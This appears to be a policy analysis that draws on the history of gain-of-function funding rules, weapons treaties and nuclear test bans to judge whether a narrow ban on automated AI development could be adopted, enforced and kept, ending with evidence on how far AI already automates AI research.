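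In the broadest sense, a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Such changes often occur in nature, and scientists also cause them deliberately. The political dispute is about the small part of this work that may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers do these experiments to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

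### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from one person to another. An American advisory board on biosecurity asked two journals to leave the methods out of the teams' papers, then reversed its advice after the teams revised them. Both papers appeared in 2012.

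That January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work on H5N1 for 60 days, and they ended up stopping for a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government released two sets of rules on 21 February 2013, a month after the researchers ended the moratorium. The moratorium covered one virus and a few types of experiment, and the people who most wanted to do those experiments agreed to it and decided when it ended.

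### The 2014 funding pause

Accidents in the summer of 2014 revived the argument. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. On 17 October the White House announced a pause on funding for some gain-of-function research.

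The pause applied to projects that officials could "reasonably" expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that had each killed hundreds of people. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* says the pause blocked both new grants and continued payments on existing ones. Scientists could keep studying natural strains of all three viruses unless they expected their tests to make a strain more dangerous.

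The government could only request a pause in gain-of-function research it did not fund. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reports that officials wanted everyone doing such research to "voluntarily pause", whether or not they had federal money.

The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. But the head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, and NIH later exempted ten of the 21, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to infect mice, which do not naturally catch it, so that they could test treatments. This was a gain of function by any ordinary definition, because the virus gained a new host, but it was unlikely to make the virus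 more dangerous to people.

Exempting nearly half the projects can look like a retreat, or like a sensible correction, because the rule's wording covered useful work that officials had not been worried about. The germline rider has no such exception, so it has blocked mitochondrial replacement for a decade. The weakness of the 2014 exceptions was that NIH, which had chosen to fund the projects, also decided which ones to exempt.

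During the pause, a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages for the government. In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and it recommended reviewing these projects individually. The health department adopted a system for individual review on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

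Even then, officials had not decided what to do with a handful of the flu and MERS studies they had stopped in 2014, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Kawaoka planned to propose the experiments he had been unable to do during the three-year pause.

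### Case-by-case review after 2017

Under the new system, a funding agency that wanted to support work likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" had to send the project to a panel of federal experts. The term meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful and that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The panel considered whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether the researchers could answer the same question more safely.

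By 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects. In 2018 it approved the first two, from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the public found out the following year from a report in *Science*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter controls, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, complained that the government had not explained its reasons or said who was on the panel.

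The number may be low because very dangerous projects are rare, as the advisory board had concluded, or because NIH sent the panel too few of them. Outsiders could not tell which, because they could not see the proposals NIH had decided not to send. The system also exempted work done to develop vaccines or monitor circulating viruses, even when the experiments resembled ones that needed review.

The pandemic also showed that a rule written with bird flu in mind could miss a virus like Covid, which kills a small proportion of the people it infects but is so contagious that it devastated the world. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the government's advisers proposed extending the review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

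### The dispute over the definition

The most bitter argument about the pause was over whether NIH had applied it to research in Wuhan, China. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, describes NIH's 2016 review of the work in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. EcoHealth reported that May that its Chinese partners had already built hybrid viruses similar to SARS, and it proposed testing whether the viruses could infect animal and human cells. NIH managers asked an internal committee to decide whether the work counted as gain of function.

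NIH let the work continue because it judged that the hybrids could not reasonably be expected to be more dangerous to people, but it required EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times faster than the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one hybrid had made mice sicker than the original virus did. These viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid, so they could not have started the pandemic.

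Officials were still arguing over the label years later. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that paid for the work, told the Senate in 2021 that it was not gain-of-function research. In 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that it was gain-of-function research in the generic sense of the term but not under the government's own definition. Both men relied on the same technical definition, but a voter who heard their answers could easily have concluded that one of them was lying.

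A Boston University experiment in 2022 raised the same difficulty. Researchers put the spike protein of the omicron variant onto the original Covid virus. The hybrid killed eight of the ten mice infected with it, whereas omicron killed none of the mice given it and the original virus killed all. Whether the hybrid had gained a function therefore depended on which parent virus it was compared with.

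Both cases were hard because the rules depended on what scientists expected to happen. An expectation is difficult to check afterwards, and researchers do experiments because they don't know the result. A ban on AI research "likely to" produce a dangerous capability would have the same flaw.

### The 2024 policy and the executive order

In May 2024 the White House announced a review system that would cover more experiments than before but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy dropped the phrase "gain of function" as too vague and referred to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would still get little detail about risky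 projects.

Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order replacing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already developed plans and procedures for rules that NIH then abandoned.

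The order required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House 120 days to write a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed in September 2025 with no policy. One appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late, so a suspension that was supposed to last a few months became the main rule for over a year.

This suspension was much less selective than the 2014 pause, covering any infectious agent or toxin instead of three kinds of virus. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH also told researchers that it would not consider requests for exceptions. Staff at the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they thought did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, according to an agency statement reposted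 in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

More than 40 awards lost their funding that July. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so few experts expect a laboratory strain to cause a sudden pandemic. Scientific societies protested in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that the suspensions would leave the country more vulnerable to disease.

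In 2014 NIH used exemptions to correct a rule that covered too much research. The 2025 definition was wider, and NIH could not use staff judgement or individual exceptions to correct it.

### The 2026 ban

The replacement policy turned a system of review into a prohibition. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also bars funding for mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life.

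A project that might produce one of these outcomes can get funding only after a new independent board has reviewed whether it would do so and made a recommendation to the funding agency. Researchers who find that their work may have produced one must stop immediately and tell the government within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

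*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the government's health preparedness agency (ASPR), calls this "a single, clear standard". Yet its definition of serious harm includes trade losses in an important farm commodity, and officials are asked in a footnote to weigh the medical benefits of some research against its dangers. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". Reardon's (2026) *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who believes the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

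The projects suspended in 2025 did not restart. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, reports that there were 40 and that some involved only the antibodies people produce against pathogens. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends only once the review board exists and agencies have published detailed guidance. The board was due in October. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance was due in either November 2026 or January 2027. In early December, it was unclear whether the board had begun work.

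| Rule | Period | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium | January 2012 to January 2013 | Experiments to make H5N1 spread between mammals |
| Funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, with exceptions |
| Case-by-case review | December 2017 to May 2025 | Federal money for creating likely pandemic pathogens without a panel's review |
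| Broader review | Due in May 2025 | Never took full effect |
| Suspension under the executive order | From May 2025 | Federal money for making any pathogen or toxin more dangerous |
| Funding ban | From July 2026 | Federal money for seven outcomes, in people, animals or plants |

### Research without federal money

None of the federal rules made these experiments illegal. Boston University told critics of its Covid hybrid that the study fell outside the review system because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. A company or foundation could have paid for any of the 21 projects the government stopped in 2014.

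The 2026 policy only partly solves this problem. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function research with other funding and report it every year. The policy "strongly" encourages the university to stop such work but does not require it to. A laboratory that takes no federal money has no duties under the policy, although officials may count its conduct against it if it later applies for federal money. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all American research of this kind would take a new law. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including the Risky Research Review Act.

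The threat of losing grants is powerful in academic biology because most large university laboratories depend on federal money. It would have far less effect on frontier AI developers, which rely mostly on private investors.

A state can restrict private research without waiting for Congress. In May 2023, Florida banned all research in the state that is likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. The state health department can go to court to stop violations. Wisconsin legislators proposed a similar ban that year, but the University of Wisconsin, where Kawaoka works, opposed the bill, and it did not pass. Florida had no laboratory as prominent in this field, so its legislators could ban the work without losing much. This is consistent with the selection objection, though two states are a small sample and Florida's Republican government was also unusually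 hostile to federal health officials.

Florida's law also took its central term from the 2017 federal system. The federal government has since replaced that term twice, so a Florida scientist now has to check an experiment against both the state and federal definitions.

### Did the pause work because it was narrow?

The case for the 2014 pause is that it was easy to adopt and did limited damage. It stopped only 21 of the tens of thousands of projects NIH supports, so most biologists were unaffected, and NIH could grant exceptions for useful work. The pause gave officials time to study the risks, and the review system that followed stayed in place for more than seven years, over twice as long as the pause. The much broader suspension of 2025 stopped tuberculosis research and drew objections from people who support strict controls.

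Critics can use the same facts to argue that the pause was too weak. At most 11 projects remained stopped until the end, and the two laboratories that had caused the original alarm later got permission to resume. NIH decided that the Wuhan experiments fell outside the definition. Nobody can tell whether the pause made an accident less likely, because such accidents are rare and the pause lasted only three years.

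The critics are right that the pause achieved little, but its narrowness is only part of the reason. The later rules cover every pathogen and still do not forbid privately funded work, because they also operate through grants. The government also let NIH judge its own projects and kept the later panel's reasoning secret, neither of which was required by limiting the 2014 pause to three kinds of virus. Officials could have kept that limit and sent doubtful projects to an independent board, as the 2026 policy now does, although that board only advises the funding agency, which still decides.

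Narrowness only partly explains why the pause was adopted. The executive branch controls how agencies award grants, so the White House could announce the pause without a vote in Congress. Trump used the same power in 2025 to impose a much wider restriction just as quickly. When a president can act alone, a broad rule may be almost as easy to adopt as a narrow one.

A rule that a president can make alone is also easy to replace. The Obama administration began the pause, the first Trump administration ended it, the Biden administration wrote a broader review system, and the second Trump administration cancelled that system and banned funding for the research. Party differences cannot fully explain these changes, since the two Trump administrations took opposite positions. Between them, a pandemic killed millions of people, and many Americans believed that it came from a laboratory.

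These rules were much less durable than the germline rider, which has few committed opponents. Pathogen research has always had both influential supporters and influential critics, so each change in politics gave one side a reason to reopen the rules. Automated AI development divides people in a similar way. If a president restricted it by executive order, AI companies could concentrate on persuading the next president to lift the restriction, and an accident could lead officials to write a far broader rule in a hurry.

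## Bans on particular weapons and on kinds of nuclear test

Presidents could keep rewriting the rules on pathogen research because they needed nobody else's consent. Most weapons bans are treaties, which no government can rewrite alone, though it can refuse to join, leave later or secretly break the rules. Weapons are also a harder test of narrow bans than cloning or embryo editing, because powerful governments have often wanted what treaties forbid.

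### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning sight with the naked eye or with glasses. It applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Countries may not use such weapons or transfer them to anyone.

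Armies may still use the lasers they relied on to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, even if one accidentally blinds somebody, provided they take precautions such as training. Lasers that only dazzle people temporarily are also legal. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, points out a grey area in the exception for attacks on optical equipment. A laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars blinds the soldier without damaging the binoculars, and she argues that nobody could call this accidental.

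Doswald-Beck, then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, also describes an argument over the word "specifically". The American delegates said the word covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have avoided the ban by giving its laser a second purpose. The Red Cross urged the delegates to state the American interpretation in the text, and they did.

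Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The United States still opposed a ban in January 1995. Its delegate said the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

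Two new products then made the threat look real. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July to support a ban. On 1 September the Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind, and the negotiators largely copied its wording. The Army received orders to cancel its rifle-mounted laser on 5 October, the day the delegates settled their text.

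The protocol on blinding lasers doesn't ban their production. Ten countries wanted it to, but four objected that a production ban would require inspections, which the conference had no time to design. A country may therefore legally build and store the lasers as long as it never uses them or passes them on.

The law professor Watts (2015) suggests in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that countries gave up little by banning blinding lasers. Lasers, like rifles, need a direct line of sight, so they reached no targets that other weapons could not. No army has been confirmed to have used a laser designed to blind in battle since 1995. The selection objection, that narrow bans last because few powerful actors wanted to do what they forbid, mostly fits this case. The American and Chinese products show that there was some demand for these weapons, but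 no army depended on them yet. AI companies already depend on AI for much of their research, so they may be past the stage at which armies gave up blinding lasers.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have adopted both narrow and broad restrictions on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The narrow rules are in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that also contains the laser ban. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed to stricter rules on mines but not to a ban.

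Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, avoided the need for consensus. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months and sign a finished treaty. Countries that opposed a ban could stay away, but they could not stop the others from signing. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

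| | CCW rules of 1996 | Ottawa treaty of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What countries must do | Use mines that detectors can find, and either fence and mark minefields or use mines that disarm themselves | Never use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines; destroy stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten |
| United States, Russia, China and India | All joined | None joined |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | Still members | Left between December 2025 and February 2026 |

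Unlike the laser protocol, the Ottawa treaty required its members to give up weapons they already owned. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Even the major powers that stayed out largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. The selection objection can't easily explain these results, because mines are a cheap and effective way to slow an invading army.

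The countries that need a weapon least tend to join a treaty banning it, which helps to explain who joined and who left. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that Israel also stayed out. All five countries that left share a border with Russia, and their reasons had little to do with the treaty's wording. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, the ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Estonia (2025) told the treaty's other members that its security had "drastically deteriorated".

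The three Baltic countries left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the five departures as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (The Baltic Times, 2025) reported that Lithuania planned to open talks on buying or making mines as soon as it had left.

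Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty, which the rules don't allow. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that monitors found Ukraine had been using mines. It also reports that Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined the treaty over the past year, which left it with 162 members. This total is a poor guide to the treaty's durability because it includes countries like the Marshall Islands, which has no army.

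The ban looked durable in eastern Europe for more than 20 years, but for most of that time member countries there did not expect an invasion. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, so fear of Russia was not enough on its own to make a country leave.

The states that left the broad ban on mines are still bound by the narrow rules of 1996, as are the major powers that never accepted the ban. But Watts thinks these rules add little to what armies already owed civilians under the general law of war. Russia is bound by them too, yet almost a quarter of Ukraine may now be contaminated with mines and other explosives. The narrow rules have lasted better as law than the ban, but they protected far fewer people where an army was determined to use mines.

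Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and later kill civilians, often children. Watts notes that armies value cluster munitions because a single one can cover as much ground as dozens of ordinary shells and can hit moving targets. Supporters of a ban again left the CCW and completed their own treaty in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China.

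Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Its parliament had voted for the exit in July 2024, a year after the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Twelve days after Lithuania left, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa landmine treaty too (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Campaigners had warned that one departure would encourage others. They may have been right, although the war in Ukraine is enough to explain both decisions.

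### Chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons began narrowly and grew. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making and storing them. Many governments also reserved the right to use them against anyone who used them first. The United States and the Soviet Union each later built legal stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes.

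The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further, banning the development, production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of an inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many of the ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. American chemical companies helped test the inspection methods and supported the treaty.

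This gives some support to starting with a narrow ban and extending it, but the extension took 68 years and owed much to events outside the treaty. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, which showed that smaller countries could build these weapons too. The end of the Cold War then gave both superpowers less reason to keep theirs. The 1925 ban probably helped by keeping chemical weapons shameful in the meantime.

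Governments have repeatedly violated both treaties. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, despite the 1925 ban. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, Syria joined the 1993 convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government. Members can demand a surprise inspection of another member's sites, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

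Watts argues that countries gave up chemical weapons fairly easily because they had not worked very well. They were expensive and slow, the wind could blow the gas back, and soldiers with masks could usually keep fighting. The violations support his argument, because the Ethiopians, Syrians and Kurdish villagers in Iraq who were attacked had little or no protection, so the weapons worked against them. In Europe during the Second World War, armies on both sides had masks and could retaliate, and neither used gas on the battlefield. The ban held best where breaking it would have gained little, as the selection objection would predict.

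### The partial and comprehensive nuclear test bans

A ban on nuclear tests restricts how countries develop a weapon but leaves the weapon legal. It is therefore the closest weapons precedent for a rule on how companies develop AI. Governments have also tried both narrow and broad test bans.

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world, and parents worried that it was in their children's milk. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 on ending all tests, but the talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three.

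In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set underground tests aside and reached agreement in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be monitored without inspections on anyone's territory. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Narrowing the ban had removed the main obstacle, the dispute over inspections, and the treaty is some of the best evidence from any field that a narrow restriction can pass where a broad one has failed.

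The narrow ban also had drawbacks. America's military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up an ambitious programme of underground tests. The United States carried out far more tests after 1963 than it had before, and all the later ones were underground. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, 33 years after the partial one. With most of the fallout gone, the public had lost much of its interest. Advocates of broad AI restrictions fear that a small win will likewise use up the pressure for a larger one. The delay doesn't prove them right, because if the three governments had insisted on a comprehensive treaty in 1963, they might well have ended up with none, in which case atmospheric tests would have continued.

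The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and at the end of 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty in October 1999, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch every violation and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

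Yet countries have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested any through the end of 2025. In October 2025 President Trump announced that American tests would resume, but his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions. A broad ban can therefore influence governments without becoming law, though any of them could end this restraint without breaking a treaty in force.

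Both outcomes fit the selection objection fairly well. In 1963 governments gave up the tests that frightened their citizens and kept the ones their weapons designers could use instead. By the 1990s the United States had data from about a thousand explosions and powerful computers to simulate more, so it gave up less by stopping than it would have earlier.

A restriction can do a lot of good even if governments give up little by accepting it. Nearly all the fallout came from the tests that the 1963 treaty banned, so a partial ban solved most of that problem. The arms race didn't depend on those tests, and it continued. A ban on automated AI development would likewise remove most of the danger if the danger comes mainly from automation. If companies could build equally dangerous systems with human researchers and more chips, the ban would do as little to stop them as the 1963 treaty did to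 stop the arms race.

### Which weapons tolerate regulation

Watts studied centuries of attempts to restrict weapons, from poison and crossbows to cluster munitions, and identified six traits that affect whether countries will accept limits on a weapon.

| Trait | Countries accept limits more readily when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The weapon adds little to what other weapons can do | They banned blinding lasers but refused specific limits on using nuclear weapons |
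| Novelty | The record is mixed | They accepted early limits on biological weapons but resisted them on submarines |
| Deployment | Few armies have the weapon | Hardly any had biological weapons when the 1925 ban covered them |
| Medical compatibility | Military doctors can't easily treat the wounds | They banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays |
| Disruptiveness | The weapon doesn't threaten to overturn the military order | Medieval armies ignored a church ban on crossbows, which threatened mounted nobles |
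| Notoriety | The public finds the weapon disgusting | Years of campaigning turned opinion against landmines |

Watts thinks effectiveness may matter most. By his criteria, automated AI development would strongly resist regulation, since the leading companies find it effective, already use it and expect it to disrupt their industry. It also isn't notorious, since the public doesn't seem to find AI self-improvement unusually frightening. The comparison is limited because Watts studied countries that could refuse to sign a treaty, and a company can't opt out of a law in the same way.

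He also found that governments can reject a total ban on a weapon and still accept limits on its use. Incendiary weapons, such as napalm, cause terrible burns but can reach soldiers in bunkers and caves. Campaigners wanted to ban them completely, but in 1980 governments agreed only to restrict their use near civilians, with the strictest limits on dropping them from aircraft. Using them against soldiers elsewhere remained legal. This is evidence that narrow rules are easier to agree on, although the narrow rule again left armies free to do what they most wanted.

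The ban on bombing from balloons is the most discouraging case in Watts's history. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when doing so had little military value. They renewed the ban in 1907, but by then aeroplanes had begun to fly, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. The ban did almost nothing to limit bombing in the wars that followed.

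Supporters of a ban on fully automated AI development argue that a rule can place little burden on companies at first and restrict them later, when the technology arrives. The balloon ban was such a rule, and it failed just as it began to matter. But it had an expiry date, so governments that disliked it only had to decline to renew it. With a permanent statute, companies would at least have to win a repeal.

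Watts acknowledges that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh anything about the weapon itself. When the traits conflict, as they do for poison, he can say only that some balancing is necessary. He also drew the traits from the same history that they are meant to explain, so they would be expected to fit it.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

A prediction is a fairer test of Watts's criteria. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied them to weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. He found signs of both tolerance of and resistance to regulation, but thought resistance would prevail, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. He concluded that countries were unlikely to agree soon to a specific ban that many would ratify, and ten years later they still haven't.

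Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding agreement by 2026, and in October 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on one. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a Peruvian diplomat then drafted a plan to complete a protocol by 2028, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Midway through the CCW's November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

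Support on this scale did not help, because the CCW works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the proposal over the last night. He writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed. Delegates had begun with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol. By two in the morning the "protocol" had become an "instrument", and nobody had settled whether it would be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the members had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

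ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement gives nations until 2028 and doesn't commit them to binding rules. Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. Russia objected to promising any limits at all, so a narrower limit would probably have fared no better, even though each milder draft should have been easier to accept.

In 1995, under the same consensus rule, members of the same convention banned blinding lasers after a few half-day sessions. The contrast is strong evidence for the selection objection, because the leading military powers had little use for blinding lasers but are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

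Løvold thinks supporters will have to look outside the CCW, as the campaign against landmines did. They could probably get a treaty that way, but without the countries that make the most advanced weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, instead argues that regulation modeled on the 1996 mine rules would do more than a ban to keep these weapons within international law. Proposing regulation was a reasonable way to seek the major powers' consent, but in November Russia would not accept even the word "restrictions".

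### Human control of nuclear launches

The United States and China have agreed on one limit to military AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check that humans remain in control.

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and members of both parties proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have required "meaningful human control" over any nuclear launch. Fox News reported that people would have had to make the final choice of target, time and place. A separate bill would have barred federal spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without such control. Congress passed a milder measure in December 2024. The defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should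 not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but it set no penalty and cut off no funding.

Both countries gave up little by making this promise. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, and AI advisers at US Central Command had already told Fox News that they meant to give people the final say even in tactical decisions. The agreement still has some value, because each government may have feared that the other would automate its launches to save time. It is also one of the few cases in which the two leading AI powers have accepted the same limit on AI.

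However, neither country is currently close to crossing this line. Both may still use AI to detect an incoming attack, judge whether it is real and recommend a response. A president might then have only a few minutes to approve a launch and no way to check how the system reached its recommendation, but the decision would still count as human under the 2024 statement.

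## Whether automated AI development can be defined and detected

The 1963 test ban succeeded partly because outsiders could detect the explosions it prohibited. Outsiders could not detect gain-of-function experiments in this way, and officials argued for years about which ones the rules covered. A ban on automated AI development would need to define the prohibited work so that companies can recognise it in advance and inspectors can check for it afterwards. This is hard because the leading companies have already automated much of their research, and few outsiders can see how much.

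### How much of the work AI already does

Automation of AI development has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic accepts that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa is a researcher at METR, but the estimate is a personal view that some colleagues dispute.

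AI also runs experiments well once a person has set the goal. Anthropic gives its new models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

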